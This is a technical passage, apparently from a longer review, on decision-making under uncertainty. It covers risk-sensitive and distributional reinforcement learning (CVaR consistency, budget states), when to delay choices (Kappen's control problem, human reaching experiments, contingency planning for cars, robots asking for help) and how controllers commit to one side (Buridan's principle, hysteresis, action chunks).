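The original methods were nevertheless much better at maximising the mean than DQN, a standard method that learns only expected returns. On 57 Atari video games, DQN's median score was 79 per cent of a human player's, compared with 178 per cent for the categorical method and 211 per cent for a smoothed version of the quantile method. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that learning the distribution mattered to an agent that acts on the mean. They suggested several reasons, including that distributions are a steadier target for a network to learn and that predicting many quantities at once improves what it learns about each situation.

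In two of their games, the network predicted distributions with separate outcomes. In Space Invaders, three of the actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game, and the network gave a return of 0 a substantial probability for each of them. In Pong, the exact moment of a reward depends on hidden information, and for five consecutive frames the network predicted two peaks, one for the reward having already come and one for it still being due. Its input didn't include past rewards, so it still gave some probability to a reward that had already come.

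*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that nearly all the evidence for gains from distributional methods comes from deep networks, and that it isn't clear whether these gains carry over to simpler tasks. High scores on Atari are therefore a reason to use distributional methods for training, but they provide little evidence about safety.

### When the worst tenth changes along the way

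Choosing by the worst tenth of outcomes becomes harder when there are several decisions in a row. Suppose a road floods on one trip in ten. The car can then take a detour, which gives a loss of 60, or drive through the water, which is equally likely to give a loss of 0 or 100. On all other trips the loss is 0. The table gives the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes.

| Plan for a flood | Judged before setting out | Judged at the flood |
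|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 60 | 60 |
| Drive through | 50 | 100 |

Before the car sets out, the worst tenth of trips is exactly the set of flooded trips, so CVaR averages over all of them and gives driving through a cost of 50. At the flood, the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes is only 1 per cent of all trips, and driving through costs 100 in every one of them. A car that plans by CVaR therefore plans to drive through when it sets out, but switches plans when it reaches the flood. Expected cost avoids this reversal because it is lower for driving through both at the start (5 against 6) and at the flood (50 against 60).

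*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) calls risk static if it is measured on the total cost and dynamic if it is measured in a nested way, stage by stage. Static CVaR favours driving through. Dynamic CVaR first gives the flood a value of 60, for the detour. It then takes the worst tenth of that value at the start, which is again 60.

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that a distributional method can converge to neither static nor dynamic CVaR if CVaR simply replaces the mean wherever the method selects an action. Such an agent takes the detour at the flood, as dynamic CVaR requires. But it carries the whole distribution back to earlier steps instead of a single risk value, so elsewhere its choice can match static CVaR instead. Suppose that one route has a one-in-ten chance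 of ice, and that on ice there is a one-in-ten chance of a crash with a loss of 100. Another route always has a loss of 20. Dynamic CVaR for the icy route is 100 on the ice and therefore 100 at the start, so the other route is better by that measure. The agent instead calculates a CVaR of 10 for the icy route, from the overall 1 per cent chance of a crash, and takes it.

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gave dynamic risk a sound theory. Its equations let an agent plan backwards from the end, as it would with expected cost, and produce a plan it never has reason to abandon. But the agent's caution compounds from step to step, and on the icy route it treats a 1 per cent chance of a crash as a certainty. Engineers who want to limit the average cost of the worst tenth of trips need static CVaR, but the car must then drive through the flood when it gets there.

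### Adding a budget to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, found a way to make an agent keep to the static plan. They started from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / q minimised over t. For a fixed t, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds t. That is an ordinary expected-cost problem as long as the agent knows how much of t is left. The remaining budget s therefore becomes part of the situation that the agent observes, and after each cost c the new budget is

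s′ = (s − c) / γ

The table gives the expected excess over the budget for a car that has reached the flood, with no discount.

| Budget left | Detour | Drive through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 |

With a budget below 20 the car should drive through, and with a budget between 20 and 100 it should take the detour. The right action therefore depends on how much of the budget the trip has already used, so a policy based only on the flood can't choose correctly in both cases.

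The last step is to choose the starting budget. For the worst tenth, q is 0.1, which is also the chance of a flood, so the formula reduces to the budget plus the smaller excess in its row. A budget of 0 gives the lowest value, 50, while budgets of 20 and 60 both give 60, so the car starts with 0 and drives through. If engineers care about the worst twentieth instead, the three budgets give 100, 100 and 60, so the car starts with 60 and takes the detour. The size of the tail affects the starting budget, and after that the car follows the budget.

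Bäuerle and Ott describe this as a consistent way to read CVaR. The agent's attitude to cost stays fixed, in that it counts only the part above a threshold, and it updates the threshold as costs accumulate. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to avoid costs below the threshold. In one of their examples, an unlucky half of cases costs 0.4 whatever the agent does later. In the lucky half, the agent can incur a further cost of 0.2 for no benefit, and the average over the worst half is still 0.4. Adding a small weight on expected cost would break such ties.

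### Tracking the size of the tail instead

A budget can take any value, which makes the planning problem larger. Many researchers therefore tracked the size of the tail, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the flood example, the worst tenth of all trips becomes the worst 100 per cent of flooded trips, so a car that tracked the tail size would average over all possible outcomes at the flood and drive through. Researchers generally believed that tracking the tail size would give the best policy if a computer divided the range of sizes finely enough.

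*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that it doesn't, however fine the division. The paper's counterexample uses rewards instead of costs and judges a policy by the average of its worst half of outcomes. There are two equally likely situations. In one, the reward is always 10. In the other, the agent can take a reward of 0 or a gamble that pays -50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If the agent always declines the gamble, the worst half averages 0. If it always accepts, the average is -14, because the worst half consists of all the outcomes at -50 and some at 10. The best possible value is 0, but the method computes 4.

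The error comes from reversing the order of two choices. CVaR is what an agent receives if an imaginary opponent chooses which half of the outcomes count. The agent must fix its policy before the opponent picks the worst half for that policy. In the method, the agent instead chooses its action after the opponent has divided the tail between the two situations. Accepting and declining look equally good at the division the method arrives at, so an agent that relies on it may accept the gamble and end up with -14.

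Tracking the tail does work for calculating the CVaR of a fixed policy, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed. It also works for choosing a policy by value at risk, which ignores how bad the tail is. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms that rely on the faulty step and at least one application to planning the motion of automated vehicles. Their result doesn't affect methods that track accumulated reward, such as Bäuerle and Ott's.

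### Distributional dynamic programming

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what agents can optimise in this way. Dynamic programming finds a good policy by repeatedly improving one step at a time, assuming that later steps are already taken care of. Ávila Pires and colleagues combined it with return distributions and a running total of past rewards, which they call stock. Stock does the same job as the budget.

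The central condition in Ávila Pires and colleagues' work is that a rule must be "indifferent to mixtures". If the rule rates one plan at least as good as another in every situation, it must still do so when chance decides which situation arises. CVaR violates this condition. In the flood example, it rates the detour better at the flood and equally good on a dry road, yet worse before setting out. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that step-by-step improvement can fail for any rule that violates the condition. When the number of steps is limited and there is no discount, meeting the condition is also enough for step-by-step improvement to work.

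Every rule that maximises an expected utility of the final total meets the condition, including getting as close as possible to a target and maximising the chance of exceeding a threshold. Bäuerle and Ott's approach extends this to CVaR, because minimising the expected excess over a budget is also a rule of this kind. Ávila Pires and colleagues showed that an agent can come as close as desired to the best static CVaR by learning a policy for all budgets and then searching a grid of starting budgets.

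Marthe and colleagues showed in 2024 that, without the running total, distributional methods can optimise only expected reward and exponential utilities. With exponential risk, unlike with CVaR, the preferred choice therefore never changes when the car reaches the flood. At θ = 0.01, exponential risk favours the detour both before setting out and on arrival, and at θ = 0.005 it favours driving through both times.

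Another of their results weakens the case for learning distributions. For expected utilities, engineers can change the reward so that an ordinary method that learns only means finds the same policy. For CVaR with no discount, the agent counts only the part of each cost that exceeds the remaining budget, so with 60 left, a cost of 100 counts as 40. The agent therefore needs the budget but not the full distribution. The distribution is still useful because the agent can use it to evaluate the same policy under many rules and to choose a starting budget. It also allows a few rules that no change of reward can reproduce, such as treating every policy with any chance of a negative total as equally unacceptable.

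When there is no limit on the number of steps, the guarantees cover only rules in which a small change in the return changes its utility only slightly. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait, and the discount shrinks the reward with every step. If the rule is to maximise the chance of a positive return, waiting one more step never looks worse, because the reward will still be positive, so the agent can wait forever and never collect it. It is still not known whether distributional methods can optimise anything other than expected utilities in this setting.

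Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent on these principles by adding the running total to a network that predicts quantiles. In a small grid world, the agent could go to a safe square worth 1 or to a square worth 3 that it could reach only by crossing a square where it lost 2 half of the time. The risky route was better on average. After a single training run, the same agent mostly took the safe route when the researchers set a small tail, and took the risky one more often as they increased the tail.

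The agent sometimes ended with a return of 0, which is poor whatever the tail size. The researchers trace this to small errors in the learned distributions. Because of these errors, the agent started with a total from which every action seemed to meet the target, so it moved at random. Meanwhile, the discount kept increasing the shortfall until no reward on the grid could cover it.

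## Deciding later

The rules so far compare the actions available to an agent now. An agent can also delay the choice and start with an action that suits both options. At first this may mean heading for the middle, as an unsafe regression policy does, so it matters when and why the agent stops heading there.

### Steering between two openings

Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, calculated how long a controller should put off such a choice. An object moves at constant speed towards a wall with two very narrow openings, at -1 and +1. The controller can steer it only sideways, and random pushes also move it sideways. In a short time dt, the sideways position x changes by

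dx = u dt + dξ

where u is the steering and dξ is a random push with mean 0 and variance ν dt. Hitting the wall has an infinite cost. Steering costs ½Ru² per unit of time, where R is a constant, so a sharp correction costs more than a gentle one that covers the same distance. If the object will reach the wall after a time T, the steering with the lowest expected cost is

u = (1/T)(tanh(x/(νT)) − x)

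This is a weighted average of two simpler instructions. Without noise, the object would reach the opening at +1 by moving sideways at a velocity of (1 − x)/T, and the opening at −1 by moving at (−1 − x)/T. The weight on each is the probability that the object would drift to that opening unsteered, given that it drifts to one of the two. The table shows the result for an object slightly right of the middle, at x = 0.2, with ν = 1.

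| Time left, T | Weight on the opening at +1 | Point aimed at | Steering, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.10 | -0.05 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | -0.003 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.38 | +0.36 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.96 | +7.6 |

The controller steers gently back towards the middle when 2 units of time are left, but towards the nearer opening when half a unit is left. For small x, the formula is close to (x/T)(1/(νT) − 1), which changes sign at νT = 1. The steering therefore opposes any drift away from the middle until νT falls below 1, and then reinforces it.

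Kappen's shorter paper, *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), gives the reason. In the remaining time T, the random pushes typically move the object by about √(νT), which equals the distance from the middle to an opening when νT = 1. Before then, the pushes may well carry the object to an opening without any effort from the controller, or undo the effort it has already made. More noise therefore means a later choice, and without noise there is no reason to wait. A controller that ignored the noise would steer at +0.4 with 2 units left, instead of at -0.05. For an object that starts in the middle, committing to one opening at the outset adds νR ln 2 to the expected cost, or about 0.69 if ν and R are both 1.

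Noise can also change which option is best. Kappen imagines a spider walking home from a bar, with a lake in its way. The shortest route is over a narrow bridge, and a sober spider should take it. A drunk spider sways and might fall in, so it should walk round the lake. While it is still far from the water, it has no reason to choose, because it can't tell where its swaying will take it.

So the optimal controller does average, but it uses different weights from a regression policy. A regression policy's weights reflect how often experts took each action, so it could aim at the wall from every distance. Kappen's weights come from the cost of the paths through each opening, and they approach 0 and 1 as the wall gets nearer. Engineers could train a regression policy to copy this controller, because each combination of x and T has only one optimal action. The policy's input would have to include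 T, because otherwise the recordings for x = 0.2 would contain both -0.05 and +0.36.

In this problem, both openings are acceptable and the controller always knows where the object is, so waiting helps only because the noise may move the object toward one of them. When only one option is right, the usual reason to wait is that the agent may learn which one it is.

### Reaching before the target is known

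Psychologists study this second kind of waiting by having people start reaching before they know which of two possible targets on a screen is real. People often set off between the two and turn towards the real target once they learn which one it is.

There are two explanations. According to the motor-averaging account, the brain prepares a movement to each target and blends them, much as a regression policy would. *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making* (2014) cites recordings in which neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, appeared to represent several targets at once. According to the performance-optimisation account, the brain prepares a single movement, aimed between the targets to keep the hand close to both.

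Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) reasoned in *Hedging Your Bets* that an optimising brain should stop aiming between two targets when doing so is no longer useful. They trained people to start reaching for a target at an exact moment. In 30 per cent of trials, the target jumped to a new place 150 to 550 milliseconds before that moment. When it jumped by 45 degrees, people often set off between the old and new positions if they had little time to react. A typical participant's starting direction shifted gradually as the time available rose from 200 to 350 milliseconds. When the target jumped by 135 degrees, the same person switched abruptly from one target to the other once the time available reached about 350 milliseconds.

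Widely separated targets also need very different muscle commands, which might blend less easily. Haith and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that kept the jump at 45 degrees but put virtual barriers between the targets. Eight people switched much more abruptly with the barriers in place. This is hard to explain if aiming between the targets is an unavoidable side effect of preparing two movements.

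Their model combines the two targets' costs, weighted by the person's current belief in each, and allows for the belief to change during the reach. It wrongly predicted that people would fully correct for large jumps sooner than for small ones, when the delay was about the same for both. Haith and colleagues could reproduce this only by adding a penalty for missing the original target, which they admit was an afterthought. They also considered whether people aim between targets for the reason in Kappen's problem, to let random errors in movement determine which target they choose. For targets 90 degrees apart, this would require people's movements to be implausibly erratic.

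Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, varied the speed of the reach instead. A slow reach leaves time to turn towards the real target, but a fast one may not. The table shows how often the 16 participants hit the target.

| Speed early in the reach | Success when aiming between | Success when aiming at one target | Share of reaches aimed between |
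|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 metres per second | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 metres per second | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

People mostly used whichever approach worked better at that speed. They chose for themselves on each trial, and three people never aimed between the targets, so the success rates may partly reflect who used which approach. But in a second experiment, which gave people less time to look at the targets, the advantage again reversed as the reaches got faster.

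In most of these tasks, the best movement and the average movement go in the same direction. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, designed an obstacle that makes the two directions differ. When it blocks the direct path to the left target, it sticks out 2 centimetres towards the middle but not at all on the outer side. All 26 people passed the obstacle on its outer, left side when they reached for the left target alone. Averaging this detour with a straight reach to the right target gives a starting direction to the left of the usual one, closer to the obstacle. Someone trying to avoid the obstacle should instead start further to the right than usual.

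When both targets were possible, people shifted by 2.7 degrees on average, away from the obstacle. The averaging model's predictions were typically off by about 13 degrees and the optimisation model's by about 2 (mean squared errors of 163.5 and 4.24 square degrees). Letting the averaging model weight the two movements unequally did not support averaging either, because the weights that best fitted these data ignored the blocked target completely. An influential earlier study had supported averaging, but its obstacle extended so far outwards that people had to pass it on the inside. Both theories predict a shift away from the obstacle in that case, and when Alhussein and Smith repeated that version with eight people, the results could not distinguish between the theories.

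They found the same pattern with forces. Sixteen people held a robotic handle that pushed the hand one way during reaches to the left or right target and the opposite way during reaches to a central target. People learned to push back, then set off between the left and right targets before the real one was revealed. The averaging account predicts that they would use the push they had learned for those two targets, but moving up the middle requires the push for the central target. On a scale from -1 for averaging to +1 for optimisation, people scored +0.77 before the reveal.

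These results are stronger evidence against averaging than for exact optimisation. Alhussein and Smith's model of optimal behaviour takes the midpoint between heading straight up the middle and keeping a full safety margin. They assumed this equal weighting instead of deriving it from how bad a collision or a late arrival would be.

Alhussein and Smith also argue that the people Haith and colleagues tested had usually identified the new target before their hands moved, so the middle course may have been a cautious correction to an existing plan. They add that the fast reaches in Wong and Haith's experiment may have led people to guess a target deliberately, which reveals little about how the brain plans movements automatically. These objections matter more for neuroscience than for the question of when hedging is worthwhile.

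Recordings from monkeys also cast doubt on parallel plans. Earlier studies averaged the activity of neurons over many trials. If a monkey usually plans to reach for a favourite target and switches when told to, the average can look like two simultaneous plans. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, recorded many neurons at once so they could examine each trial separately. In their two monkeys, only 6 and 3 per cent of the activity on two-target trials looked like two plans, compared with 84 and 87 per cent in simulations with two plans. However, the targets were on opposite sides, so aiming between them would not have helped, and the monkeys normally learned the right target before they had to move.

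Some researchers still defend the averaging view. *An integrative computational approach for obstacle avoidance during action selection* (Zhong, Pouratian and colleagues, 2025) models a reach as a changing mixture of separate policies for approaching targets and avoiding obstacles, each weighted by its effort and its chance of success. In simulations, the hand sometimes starts towards an obstacle before curving away, as people's hands sometimes do. Kappen's formula shows that a mixture with suitable weights can be optimal. Alhussein and Smith's results rule out mixtures with fixed weights, but not mixtures whose weights change.

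*Deciding While Acting* (2023) studies choices made during a movement, and its results fit both accounts. People also differ in how they respond to the same uncertainty. *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* (2022) links the choice between committing and hedging to how willing a person is to take risks for a reward.

### Planning for both outcomes

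Engineers can make a controller plan for what it will learn, which they call contingency planning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review such methods. In branching model predictive control, the plan is a tree. It starts with a shared trunk, a sequence of actions that the car will take whatever happens, and then splits into a branch for each possible development. The planner minimises the average cost of the branches, weighted for example by their probabilities, under the condition that

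uₖ(b) = uₖ(b′) for every step k at which the car cannot yet tell branch b from branch b′

As in ordinary model predictive control, the car carries out only the first action of the plan's trunk and then replans.

In the pedestrian example, the car could also slow down for a second before choosing a side. Suppose slowing down has a cost of 2, and the pedestrian always steps one way or the other within that second. As before, a collision has a cost of 100 and braking has a cost of 6.

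| Plan | Pedestrian steps right (60%) | Pedestrian steps left (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left now | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Pass on the right now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Brake | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow down, then pass on the clear side | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pass on the clear side now | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last plan is impossible because its first action depends on something the car doesn't know yet. A planner would choose it anyway if the condition on shared actions didn't rule it out. The best remaining plan is to slow down and then pass.

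The car stays in the middle of the lane while it slows down, much as it would under a regression policy, but it has a plan for leaving the middle.

Slowing down is better than passing at once unless one side has more than a 98 per cent chance of being clear. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a planner could treat another road user's intention as settled once its probability passes a threshold, for example 95 per cent. That threshold would be too low here, because passing at 95 per cent has an expected cost of 5.

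In Zheng and colleagues' version of the problem, the car must also stay safe on every branch, however unlikely. The probabilities affect only the choice among plans that meet this requirement. The guarantee covers only the branches in the tree, so if engineers leave out the possibility that the pedestrian stands still, the plan may contain no response to it. The guarantee also ends when the plan ends, unless every branch finishes in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely.

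A car can also wait so long that it has no safe options left. Zheng and colleagues use the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no action can prevent a failure. Suppose a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for 1.5 seconds before it must brake. At 15 metres per second, it needs 22.5 metres and has less than 0.2 seconds. Slowing down early therefore gives the car more time to learn what the pedestrian will do.

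Recent planners differ mainly in how they build the tree. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate a short shared segment for the whole scene and several possible continuations. It then scores each candidate plan on the shared segment and the continuations combined. *CogDrive* (2025) requires the first phase of the plan to be safe under every predicted behaviour. After that, an emergency branch still accounts for all the predictions, while a normal branch follows the prediction that best fits the other vehicles' behaviour so far.

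The tree also depends on whether other drivers respond to the car. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes both versions. In the simpler one, the other driver keeps doing what they are doing now, with random variation. In the second, a model predicts how the driver will react to the car. For example, the driver might take the gap if the car slows down.

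Trees grow quickly with the number of other road users. Five pedestrians who can each step left or right give 32 combinations. *Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by planning a single path and checking it against every predicted behaviour. In the pedestrian example, the only such plan that is safe in both cases is to brake, because the planner doesn't account for later observations. But it plans again after each step, so it can release the brakes and pass once the pedestrian has moved. The car would lose some time by braking harder than necessary, though perhaps not much.

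Zheng and colleagues call for standardised benchmarks to test contingency planners, and for hybrid designs in which a separate safety system checks the plan and overrides it if necessary.

### Asking for help

A robot can also wait by asking a person what to do, but it needs a rule for when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's uncertain guesses into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

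A language model first proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The language model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the researchers calibrate them on example situations where they know the right option.

Suppose there are 400 examples and the robot should succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. For each example, the researchers calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. They sort the scores and take the 341st smallest, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which they round up. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If the model gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, the robot keeps only that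 option and goes ahead.

This works because the score of a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401 scores. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, just over 85 per cent, and in that case the set contains the right option. This figure averages over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. In practice, they choose a slightly stricter threshold to be 99 per cent confident that the guarantee holds for the calibration set they have.

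For tasks with several steps, the researchers score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. In one test, GPT-3.5 tended not to choose the first two options on the list, whatever they were. The robot's plans were still right 87 per cent of the time, above the target of 85 per cent, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of trials. With a version of PaLM-2L, a Google language model, it asked for help in 67 per cent.

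In the main test on a real robot arm, the robot sorted toy food by a person's preferences, which it knew only in part. The target was 75 per cent. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a threshold, and with a robot that never asks.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
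|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding up probabilities | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking almost doubled the success rate, but the robot needed a person in nearly every trial. KnowNo's plans were right in 76 per cent of trials, slightly above the target. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can still fail to carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the language model has a correct description of the scene, people answer correctly, and new situations resemble the calibration examples.

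The success rate is also an average over situations, so a robot that succeeds 85 per cent of the time overall may do much worse in a rare kind of situation, where mistakes may be most serious. The method counts every wrong option as one failure, as zero-one loss does, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as sorting a sweet into the wrong pile. Engineers can set a higher success rate for dangerous tasks, but then the robot will ask for help more often.

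*Smart sensing-enabled risk-aware nitrogen prescriptions via conformal profit bounds for precision agriculture* (2026) gives figures for this trade-off in agriculture. Its system recommends how much fertiliser to use, or makes no recommendation when the uncertainty is too high. Raising the target coverage from 90 to 95 per cent increased the share of sites without a recommendation from 18.4 to 27.9 per cent.

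A set with two options doesn't show whether both are acceptable or only one is. If someone asks for a soda and would be happy with either of the two on the table, asking which one they want wastes their time. Ren and colleagues extended the guarantee to such cases by requiring the set to contain at least one acceptable option. But the robot still asks whenever the set holds more than one option, so it may ask about choices that don't matter.

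### When waiting fails

Let B be the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve by acting now. Waiting has a cost of w, and with probability r the agent learns which action is right and can then act at no further cost. Otherwise it has to choose without knowing, at an expected cost of B′. Waiting is worthwhile if

w + (1 − r)B′ < B

In the pedestrian example, B, the cost of braking now, is 6, and w is 2. If the car can still brake just as easily after waiting, B′ is also 6, and waiting is worthwhile when r is above one third. If the car would have to brake harder, B′ is 10, and r must be above 60 per cent. If it would be too close to stop and have to guess a side, B′ is the expected cost of guessing, 40, and r must be above 90 per cent.

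If no information will come, r is 0 and waiting only makes the outcome worse. This is true in the miners puzzle, where the water will arrive before the rescuers can find out where the miners are. Sometimes the information exists but the agent can't perceive it. A car whose camera is too coarse to show which way a pedestrian is leaning gains nothing from more images of the same quality. If both options are acceptable and equally good, as with the parked lorry, learning more wouldn't improve the choice, so B is 0 and any delay is a loss.

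Delaying a decision may leave too little time to use new information. At the higher speed in Wong and Haith's experiment, everyone learned the right target during the reach, but people who had aimed between the targets learned it too late to use it, and they succeeded less often than those who guessed.

Waiting can also go on for too long. Zheng and colleagues note that planners which only accept moves that are safe against the worst that other road users might do can suffer from the "frozen robot problem", in which no move is acceptable and the robot stays where it is. This may only waste time in a warehouse, but stopping on a fast road is dangerous. Suppose a car that stops in its lane has a 10 per cent chance of being hit from behind, and any collision counts as a loss of 100. Stopping then has an expected loss of at least 10, while passing on a side that is 95 per cent likely to be clear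 has an expected loss of only 5.

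## Keeping to one choice

A controller can pick a safe side at every instant and still hit the obstacle if it doesn't keep to one side. Suppose the car moves 8 centimetres sideways in each step and has 25 steps before it reaches the obstacle. If all 25 steps go the same way, it reaches the safe offset of 2 metres. If the controller instead picks a side at random at each step, with equal probability, most of the steps cancel out. About 98.5 per cent of the time, the car is still within 1 metre of the centre after 25 steps and hits the obstacle.

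If the controller draws left 60 per cent of the time, the expected offset after 25 steps is -0.4 metres, the same as the output of a regression policy trained on that mix. Sampling therefore avoids the average only if the controller keeps one draw for the whole manoeuvre. If it holds each draw for only five steps, the car still ends up within 1 metre of the centre 62.5 per cent of the time.

### Continuity and Buridan's principle

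A deterministic policy might avoid this by always going left from some positions and right from others. But a continuous policy, such as a regression policy, must still aim at the obstacle from some position in between, by the intermediate value theorem.

Let π(x) be the offset the policy outputs for an observation x, with π(x₀) = -2 and π(x₁) = +2. Take a continuous path of observations from x₀ to x₁, such as the views from successive points across the lane, and let g(s) be the output at a fraction s along it. Then g is continuous, with g(0) = -2 and g(1) = +2. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values, so g(s) = 0 for some s.

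The same is true of every offset from -1 to +1, so there is a band of dangerous positions. If the output changes by at most L metres for each metre the car's position shifts, this band is at least 2/L metres wide, or 5 centimetres when L = 40.

In *Buridan's Principle*, Leslie Lamport (1984) applies the same reasoning to physical mechanisms. He starts with the old puzzle of an ass that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. An ass that starts at a bale stays there. If its position after a given time depends continuously on where it started, some starting points must leave it between the bales, however long that time is. Lamport concludes that no mechanism can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision from a continuous input within a fixed time.

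Lamport gives the example of a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. If the car keeps its speed, it will hit the tree from some starting positions. A driver who can stop can always avoid the tree by slowing down more the closer the car's course is to it. But once the car has stopped, the driver could take arbitrarily long to choose a side. Random disturbances don't guarantee an escape, because they can hold the car at the point of indecision as well as push it away. A fixed rule, such as always passing on the right, removes the decision, but no driver would follow it if the tree stood at the right-hand edge of the road.

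In practice, a little extra time makes indecision very unlikely. Lamport notes that the probability that a well-designed computer circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. Suppose a controller's initial leaning towards one side doubles every tenth of a second until it is large enough to settle the choice. After one second, the controller is still undecided only if its initial leaning was less than a thousandth of the size needed, and after two seconds, less than a millionth.

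### Switching sides with a margin

A computer can switch sides abruptly, for example by steering left whenever the car's measured position is left of centre and right otherwise. The band of dangerous positions then almost disappears, but small measurement errors can keep the car in the middle. Suppose the car is 4 centimetres right of centre and the sensor places it 5 centimetres too far left. The computer steers left, which takes the car to 4 centimetres left of centre. If the next error is 5 centimetres to the right, the car goes back. With steps a tenth as long, errors a tenth as large would be enough to keep the car in the middle.

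Random errors would seldom alternate this regularly, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (2025) rejects switching without memory because, in the worst case, arbitrarily small noise can make it fail.

The usual remedy is hysteresis: changing sides only when the other side is better by a set margin. Suppose a car has 2.05 metres of clearance on the left and 2.00 on the right, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A controller that always steers towards the larger reading goes right 36 per cent of the time, so after 25 steps the car is on average only about 55 centimetres left of centre. If the controller changes sides only when the other side's reading is at least 50 centimetres larger, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of changing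 sides during those 25 steps.

Hysteresis requires the controller to store which side it is on. Control theorists represent this memory by a variable q, which is 0 or 1. q stays constant until the vehicle enters a specified region, then switches to the other value. The region for switching from 0 to 1 is separate from the region for switching back, so small errors near one boundary can't make q flip repeatedly.

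Systems that combine continuous motion with such jumps are called hybrid systems. Ricardo Sanfelice, Andrew Teel and colleagues used this approach to design a controller that steers a vehicle in a plane past an obstacle to a target, from any starting point and despite small errors. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) extends this to higher dimensions. Its controller switches between heading for the target and following the obstacle's boundary, with a hysteresis zone between the two. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) proves that a controller of this kind keeps the vehicle out of the obstacle and brings it to the target.

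These proofs assume that q jumps instantly, which no physical device can guarantee, according to Lamport's principle. However, a digital circuit can make the risk of still being undecided negligible in far less time than a steering step takes.

### Action chunks

Many learned policies have no variable like q. They keep to a choice by predicting a chunk of actions and carrying out several of them before predicting again. All the actions in a chunk come from one draw, so a 25-step chunk can take the car past the obstacle. With shorter chunks, the policy may draw again before the car has passed and pick the other side.

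Longer chunks also make a robot slower to respond to surprises. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off in Push-T by adding random disturbances to the robot's actions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | No disturbance | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several actions from each chunk | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| New chunk at every step | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
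| New chunk at every step, with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Keeping to a chunk of actions worked best when there were no disturbances, but worst when there were. Bidirectional Decoding draws many candidate chunks at each step and favours those close to the chunk in progress. It also favours candidates that resemble the output of a well-trained policy and differ from that of a poorly trained one. The method roughly doubled the computing time.

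A simpler method, temporal ensembling, averages the actions that overlapping chunks predict for the same moment. If one chunk passes the obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the average heads straight at the obstacle. In Liu and colleagues' tests on seven simulated tasks, averaging helped on several but reduced success on two. Combining it with Bidirectional Decoding raised the mean improvement over the plain policy from 32 to 46 per cent. Averaging is probably safer in this combination because the chunks that Bidirectional Decoding selects tend to follow the same route.

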